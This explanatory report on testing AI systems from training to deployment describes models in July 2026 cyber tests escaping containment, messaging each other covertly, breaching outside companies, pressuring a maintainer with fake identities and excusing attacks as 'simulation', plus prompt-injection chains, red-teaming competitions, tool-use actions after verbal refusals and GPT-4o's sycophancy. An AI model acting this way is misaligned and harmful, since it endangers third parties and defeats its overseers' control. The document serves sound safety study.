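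When a model recognises that it is being tested, a failure is more informative than a pass, because the model has still misbehaved. But what such misbehaviour implies for real use became disputed after two security incidents in July 2026.

### Two tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

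OpenAI ran many copies of the model and meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another, but the copies bypassed both restrictions. They exchanged messages through a shared internal service and searched outside systems for answers. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some copies declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

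Much of this effort was pointless even as cheating, because most of the copies already had the flag. They had read online that the test's grader also checked how a model had obtained the flag, so some continued for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it. This was also evaluation awareness, but here it made the models' behaviour worse.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed the models' habit of cheating, their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, their unauthorised communication, and their readiness to adopt goals from one another. It also blamed its own precautions. It already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but had not extended this monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Two researchers from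 METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, carried out a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Afterwards OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. A test of the bare model can therefore greatly overstate the danger of the product. In this case, however, OpenAI was running the bare model.

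The institute's security staff discovered the UK incident on 28 July, when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

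Nine out of 43 is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5 because the runs were not independent. One copy of the model left public messages offering to collaborate, and later copies found and used what it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute had opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring. It also concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within limits.

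Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its Claude models had attacked real systems in seven runs of cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| | OpenAI's tests | UK AISI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models got round the block | Deliberately open | Open by mistake |
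| Product safeguards | Reduced | Filters off | Filters off |
| How the incident came to light | Security alert, 11 days after the models had regained internet access | Security alert, about three days after the first unauthorised action | Search of old transcripts |

In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the session. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that these copies judged the evidence to come from a real system in 79% of cases, while the model had made that judgement for 1% of its actions during the incident. When the researchers reran parts of the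 session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The institute reached a similar view of its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things. The researchers advise testers to count misbehaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. This seems right, because if testers excused such failures, the models that most often called their situation a simulation would look the safest.

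Newer models did better, but the two organisations disagree about why. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training are probably responsible. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often mentioned that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as whether the models are better trained or better at recognising tests. More simulated tests cannot easily settle this, because the models may recognise those too.

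### Why testing the final checkpoint can be too late

Testing only the finished model before release would have missed the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model responsible. The warning signs came during training. On 12 May one copy left a note asking others for a missing file, and by late May staff on one team had seen copies exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much these signs mattered. They closed the routes they knew of and restarted the tests, and the models found new routes within days.

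One of Anthropic's incidents, in January 2026, also involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that harm no longer begins at release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him as saying that a capable misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already".

Earlier testing also makes flaws easier to fix. If a model starts cheating more often halfway through training, the developer can look for the tasks that reward cheating and remove them before the habit grows. A test of the final checkpoint may find the same habit, but by then months of training may have strengthened it, and the developer has a launch date to consider.

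Testing before internal use has limits. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network are hard to reproduce in a day. More testing during training would also mean running capable models with their filters off more often, which is how all of these incidents happened. And it would need more time from outside testers, some of whom told Axios they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

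Continuous monitoring is a partial answer. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of its incidents. The ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

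Anthropic also conceded that nothing in its pre-release audits had indicated misconduct this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise in which some signs pointed to a simulation, others pointed to a real system, and no permitted solution existed. It has now added one, which will help with later models that face the same situation.

### Apertus 1.5 and the last stage a developer controls

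A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can still add a filter or withdraw a model after release. Apertus 1.5, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is one project that published its weights. It also released the training data, code and checkpoints from each stage of training, including base models. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's two models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and accept text, images and audio.

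Before release the developers ran safety benchmarks and checked for invented facts and needless refusals. They also tested the models by hand in nine areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- dual-use knowledge and insurgency
- information operations
- sexual abuse, including of children
- offensive cybersecurity
- prompt injection through images and other media
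- harmful disinformation
- harmful health advice
- defamation of private individuals

Anyone who downloads Apertus can fine-tune it, connect it to tools or start from the base model. A retrained copy may therefore comply with requests that the developers saw the finished model refuse. The most informative tests for an open-weight developer use elicitation, because users can apply the same techniques. Developers can also test for prompt injection by checking whether a model follows an instruction hidden in an image, but they cannot know whether a bank will later give that model access to account records.

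People have to accept a usage policy to download the project's finished models, and the same system lets the developers send them updates. It does not let the developers see the conversations that follow. The stakes are lower than for the strongest commercial models because fully open models remain less capable.

Openness lets outsiders run tests that require a model's weights and training data. The teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing experiment needed both, and outsiders can rarely get them from a commercial developer. Anyone can download them for Apertus, along with the intermediate checkpoints, and look for when in training a flaw first appeared.

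## Tests of the deployed system

A bank that downloads Apertus, or pays for a commercial model, still has to write a system prompt, choose filters and connect the model to its own records. The resulting system can be more or less safe than the original model.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that could use software tools. All six sometimes refused a harmful request in their written reply while carrying out the forbidden action through a tool, so a tester who read only the replies would have missed these failures. The researchers also tried external controls that enforced rules on the models' actions as they happened. These controls reduced information leaks in all six systems, but there was no sign that the models attempted fewer forbidden actions.

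### What each added part can introduce or hide

The system prompt is easy to change but unreliable. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, 219 cases of a model refusing a request in words but carrying it out anyway remained even when the system prompt stressed safety. A prompt can also hide a flaw. If the bank tells its chatbot to discuss only banking, testers who ask only about mortgages will not learn how it answers a customer in despair over a debt.

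A filter can hide a model's flaws from testers. If the bank's testers see no fraudulent letters, the model may be refusing to write them or the filter may be blocking them, and the testers will learn which only when the filter fails. Filters can also introduce flaws, as in the coding test where Anthropic's cyberattack filter passed requests to an older, more vulnerable model.

Retrieval, which gives a model documents to answer from, can make its replies less safe, although many people expect the opposite. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first alone and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the documents, and unsafe replies rose sharply. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful content in the documents explains little of this increase, because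 only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and the rate was still 7.9% with harmless sets. The models sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, and sometimes added information that was not in the documents and that they had not given when asked the question alone.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by controlling which documents five open models received. The table gives the share of 346 harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

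| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Related documents without the answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Because a correct answer is not always harmful, the researchers also had three automated graders judge safety. By that measure, related but harmless documents made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi slightly less safe, while the other three models gave unsafe answers at about their usual rate or less often. The 2025 finding therefore holds for only some models. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe when the documents contained the answer, so a bank that chose its model from a ranking of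 models tested without documents could choose badly.

The last column shows how a flawed model can end up in a tolerable product. A chatbot that answers only from mortgage leaflets will rarely explain how to make a weapon, even if the underlying model wouldn't refuse to. But this safety comes from a lack of information, so it could disappear when someone adds new documents.

Tools let models take actions, and refusal training carries over poorly to tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports tests with 2,304 prompts in which models used a tool to go ahead with up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so something else about having tools also matters.

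Memory lets one conversation affect the next. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that memory can make an assistant more useful while increasing the risk to privacy. It can also preserve a mistake. If the bank's chatbot wrongly records in March that a caller has proved their identity, it may act on that record in June. Testers will miss this if they start every conversation with an empty memory.

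Compression is the part a bank is least likely to know about, because the company hosting the model may apply it to save money. The usual method, quantization, stores a model's numbers with fewer binary digits, or bits. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models cut to 3 bits gave biased answers to between 6% and 21% of the test items on which they had previously shown no bias. Perplexity, the standard check for damage, measures how poorly a model predicts text. It rose by less than 11% in the most resilient model, which gave little warning of the bias.

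Hosts can also compress the model's record of the current conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes 11 models whose safety behaviour broke down suddenly at different settings, from 6 bits in one model to 2 bits in another. Measuring perplexity did not reveal the breakdown. A third method shortens long documents before the model reads them, and *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that this made refusals less frequent. However, *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more. Without testing the compressed version, a bank cannot predict whether its own model will refuse more or less often.

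### How a hidden instruction reaches the accounts

In the bank's prompt-injection case, the failure begins when an employee asks for a summary of the fraudster's complaint. The retrieval software finds the attached letter and adds its text, including the hidden part, to the model's input, along with the system prompt and the employee's question. The model receives all of this as one stream of text and can identify which parts are instructions only by using patterns it learned in training.

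If the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, it requests the last ten transfers from the account tool. The tool checks the employee's login, which is valid, and returns the transfers. The model then uses a second tool to send them to the fraudster, and the employee reads a normal summary of the complaint.

The retrieval software found the right letter, and the account tool checked the login correctly. A test of the model alone could not produce this failure because it would have no letter, account tool or accounts. It is useful to give the model mock documents and measure how readily it obeys hidden text, but the harm also depends on what the bank lets the chatbot do. If the account tool opens only the record of the customer who complained, and nothing can leave the bank without approval, a model that obeys the letter can do much less damage.

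Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to a company's emails and files, had this kind of flaw. Qi and colleagues cite the vulnerability, called EchoLeak, in which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. Researchers reported it publicly in 2025, and Microsoft patched it.

### Parts that belong to different companies

There may be nobody responsible for testing the whole path from the letter to the accounts. Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of a system's parts a "cascade". Each part changes what the next one receives, so it can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of an earlier part. For example, a safety instruction from the model's developer may conflict with one from the bank. Good test results for every part therefore do not guarantee that the system works well.

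The number of combinations makes this worse. A product with six added parts, each with three possible settings, has only 18 settings to check if the parts are tested separately, but 729 possible configurations. Agents, which choose their own tools as they work, can put together a combination that nobody planned.

One objection is that the bank doesn't need to understand any of this, because it can test the finished chatbot as a black box by sending in letters and checking whether it reveals account details. Such a test includes every interaction between the parts that occurs while it runs, and Neumann and Singh accept that it avoids the problem of seeing into each part. It may be enough for deciding whether to launch.

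A black-box test is less useful for deciding what to do after a failure. A leaked transfer list could be the fault of the model's developer, the filter's supplier or the bank employee who set the tool's permissions, and the output looks the same in each case. The test also covers only the combinations that happen to come up. To find the cause, testers have to change one part at a time, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser did with their documents, or keep records of what passed between the parts. Both methods require cooperation between companies that may prefer to blame each other.

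Neumann and Singh's paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure any cascades. The experiments on retrieval, tools and compression support its central claim, since models behaved differently when their surroundings changed. But these experiments mostly changed one thing at a time, so they provide little evidence of how often three or four parts combine to cause a failure.

### Red teaming by people and by programs

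Red-teaming a deployed system by hand is slow and somewhat expensive, and two teams may find different flaws. Programs can test the system much more often. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that tests of a banking chatbot need attacks about banking, since a low success rate for irrelevant attacks is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

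A typical program proposes several attacks, scores how close each came to working, keeps the best ones and varies them. This doesn't always take many queries. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes a program that searches an agent's surroundings for injected instructions. In one set of tests, even the most demanding kind of attack took an average of about 127 queries per audit.

Programs that attack the model alone are a poor substitute for testing the deployed system. An and colleagues found that prompts that broke a model's safeguards without retrieval failed once retrieval was switched on. Tuning the prompts to the retrieved documents helped, but changing a prompt could also change which documents were retrieved. So the bank cannot assume that an attack that works on the model will work on its product, or that the product is safe because an attack on the model failed.

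In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition in attacking AI agents, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers prepared 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Attackers controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. To win, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

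They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3% of attempts), with at least one success against every model. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are lower than the rate of harmful actions because an attack counted only if the model also concealed what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. The actions it didn't hide matter too, since if a bank's chatbot loses account data, admitting it does little to reduce the harm to the bank.

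Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries, if attempts were independent. Successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so attackers did not run out of ideas.

Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. The organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks from the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One attack template needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A fraudster could therefore use a tested attack on the bank's chatbot without having studied it. Of the selected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the selection included attacks developed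 against the older model.

The competition was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. A fraudster would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent. They did not study attackers who adapt over a longer conversation. The tools were also simulated, so the results describe models in realistic settings more than finished products.

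*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, argues that competitions are valuable because real attackers, unlike a fixed test, keep changing their methods. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also set up a three-week public contest to attack the software that surrounds agents in real products.

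Fixed tests can greatly overstate how well defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero. The original tests had mostly used lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table shows results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

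| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of known attacks | 96% for the one tested on agents |
| Detectors | A separate model looks for attacks and blocks them | Above 90% for three, 71% for a fourth |
| Comparison | Runs the model again without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

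Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, and 2% of the time against the training defence. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The study also compared people with programs. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This suggests that a bank should not rely on programs alone, but it does not show that a typical tester beats a program, because the human result pools the efforts of a whole crowd.

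Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources, which in the detector tests included the detector's confidence score. Their results show that determined attackers can break these defences, but not what resources a real attacker would need. They still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. It is safer for the bank to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the chatbot can do when that happens.

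### The exercise that found 139 ways round safeguards

In October 2024, red-teamers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, tested products as well as a model. Kennedy and colleagues, who include the exercise's organisers from Humane Intelligence, say they chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in NIST's ARIA pilot. Two teams tried to produce failures in six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.

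The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers attended over two days. The targets were Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, a video-avatar generator from Synthesia, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, one participant recalls attacking ordinary chat, document retrieval and video generation.

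The teams found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. Some attacks used languages other than English, and others exposed personal data or obtained help with cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

The full report never came out. According to The Decoder, people familiar with it told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said such studies had already been very difficult to publish under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In July 2025, the new administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

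The number 139 shows that a few dozen people could find many weaknesses in two days, but without the report, outsiders cannot tell how serious these were, how many had a common cause, or whether the companies fixed them. Company representatives attended and could learn from the results, but other businesses building on the same products could not.

### Why a changed prompt needs a new test

All these tests measure the system as it was on the day of testing. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of these replies came without users prompting for such content.

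xAI blamed a software update rather than the language model. In a statement that the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, the company said it normally tests a new model alone, then connects it to Grok's system prompt and tools and tests the whole. On the night of 7 July, however, an update to other code added a set of old instructions to the chatbot's input. They told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. When those posts were extremist, Grok tended to agree with them. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

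xAI said it had found the responsible lines by running experiments with different versions of the instructions. It could do this quickly because it controlled the model, the prompt and the code that joined them. It then removed the instructions, reran the posts that had set off the failure, and added monitoring and checks before release.

If this account is right, no earlier test of the model or the complete product could have caught the fault, because the instructions had not yet been added. The statement does not say what tests, if any, the update went through. Members of Congress asked about this in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), noting that xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" for a similar failure in May and had promised that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. Reviewing edits to a prompt may not be enough if other software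 can add text to it.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called xAI's explanation "easily falsified". The published evidence for the cause comes from xAI, so outsiders cannot rule out that the model or its training contributed. Whatever the cause, a short test of the updated chatbot on hostile posts would have had a good chance of revealing the problem, given how readily it appeared in public.

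A practical approach is to rerun a fixed set of test conversations after every change to the prompt, filters, documents, tools or compression. This catches old faults that return, but a new tool also needs new attacks, because the old set contains no attempts to misuse it. Srivastava and colleagues likewise recommend repeating red teaming whenever an application's structure changes. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI commits to fully assessing its frontier models at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller tests at certain trigger points. An annual assessment would probably miss a fault that lasts 16 hours.

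### Who tests a product built on open weights

A bank that builds on downloaded weights has to test the whole system itself or pay a contractor to do it. It also has to test any compressed version of the model it uses, since the developer's results may apply only to the original.

Kennedy and colleagues doubt that many application developers do this. Most people who can run expert red teaming at scale work for the AI laboratories, and a company that builds on a model may be unable to test it properly or may trust that it is safe. The researchers propose public exercises partly to help small and medium-sized firms.

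Open weights make some of the work easier. The bank can hold the model fixed while it changes the filter or the documents, whereas a commercial supplier might update the model mid-test. The bank can also check for damage from compression. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes a diagnostic that needs only 20 prompts to predict how a model will fail under compression and which remedy to use. But Neumann and Singh note that open weights reveal nothing about the other parts of a system, so a bank that buys its filter or hosting from a supplier still cannot inspect them.

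## Tests with users and real conversations before full release

However often a bank reruns its test conversations, they cover only the questions it thought to include. Customers phrase things in their own way, come back the next day, and sometimes act on what the chatbot told them. Developers can learn from this behavior before full release by letting some people use the chatbot early or by testing it on past user conversations.

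### What each method measures

In a user study, the developer recruits people, lets them use the product, and asks them about it afterwards, as NIST did with its field testers. This is a good way to learn what people understood and what they plan to do next. But participants know they are in a study, and a few dozen of them are unlikely to run into a rare fault. The results can also be descriptive, like the largely qualitative section on users' experiences that Anthropic added to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

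Expert testers use the model for long periods and judge whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Its testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. They can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, but they often report only an impression, which is hard to weigh against a numerical test result.

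In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. With enough users, an A/B test can detect very small differences. If 80% of ratings for the bank's old chatbot are positive and the true figure for the new one is 81%, about 25,000 ratings per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the test covers only what the developer chose to record, and the developer usually averages the results over all users.

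A staged release gives the product to a small group first and widens access as results come in. It can reveal problems that no one chose to measure, because people use the whole product for their own purposes and can complain about it. Any harm falls on the early users, and a small group will miss rare faults.

OpenAI used this approach internally for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited, monitored group of staff tried the model, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and changed both the model and its monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved,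 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

Early access is riskier when the product can act, since a mistake by the bank's chatbot could move real money. Developers can avoid this risk with shadow running, in which they give a new agent real inputs and record what it tries to do, but block its actions. The bank could copy each customer's message to the new chatbot and compare the transfers it tries to make with those the old one made. Shadow running works best for the agent's first action. If the agent asks for a balance and receives no answer, it cannot continue as it would in real use, so the tester has to supply a realistic answer.

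### Why approval ratings can reward a flaw

People usually rate a reply before they know whether it was any good. A bank customer who reads that a stolen card has been blocked may give the chatbot a thumbs-up out of relief. If the card is still active, the customer will find out later from a statement and probably won't change the rating. An honest reply saying that the card system is slow and the customer should phone the bank might well get a worse rating.

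Suppose the bank tests a warmer, more agreeable version of its chatbot. In 95% of conversations the new version does no harm, and approval rises from 80% to 82%. In the other 5%, a customer describes a bad plan, such as putting all their savings into a friend's business. The old version objects to the plan and gets 50% approval, while the new one encourages it and gets 90%. Overall approval rises from 78.5% to 82.4%, and about half of that gain comes from the bad advice.

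A larger A/B test would not fix this, because it would only measure approval more precisely. The bank would have to examine the risky conversations separately or check weeks later what happened to the customers. Ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that everything went right.

The problem gets worse if the developer also trains the model on the ratings. The model then learns to do whatever users rate highly, including any flaws they like, and will tend to look improved in an A/B test that uses the same kind of rating.

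### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI published two accounts within about a week of the launch. The first, shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published on 2 May, explained how the update had passed the company's tests.

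The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

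The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Their results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

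The A/B tests also looked good, since the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Only the expert testers had doubts. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

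OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective objections. It released the update, citing positive signals from users in the A/B test, and later called that decision "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" without naming a person or team.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users may have exposed the flaw so quickly because they could describe what was wrong, while the A/B test mostly measured ratings and usage.

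A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the sycophantic version, but only if someone had read what the early users wrote. If OpenAI had watched only the approval rate, it would probably have continued the rollout.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It would also give more weight to expert testers and sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had already said in its first account that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

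OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt that something was off about updates that later caused no trouble, so it is hard to judge whether the company should have heeded their warning about this one. If they felt this way about most updates, the warning was weak evidence, and blocking every such launch would have meant releasing very little. The company could instead have asked the testers for examples and built a quick test from them, which might have shown how often the problem occurred before the update was launched.

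### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to try a model on real conversations without showing its replies to users. Williams and colleagues call it deployment simulation. It works in five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and discards everything that followed.
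2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A second model grades each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast for the released product.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations and checks the forecasts.

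For example, the bank could take last month's conversations about stolen cards, replace the old chatbot's answers with the new one's, and count how often the new one falsely claims to have blocked a card.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tools. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how, for example, a bank's chatbot that runs on one of those models behaves.

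The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4, made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

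Deployment simulation usually predicted correctly whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times (92%), compared with seven (54%) for OpenAI's challenging prompts. It was wrong once, when it predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less sexual content than GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 produced more. Across all the tracked categories, including deception and similar misconduct, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with changes that large.

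Thirteen cases are not many, and the two methods differed in only five of them. Three of those five concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts had produced none from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the challenging prompts seven out of ten. But it is a weakness of the challenging prompts that they produced no extremist content while its real rate rose and fell.

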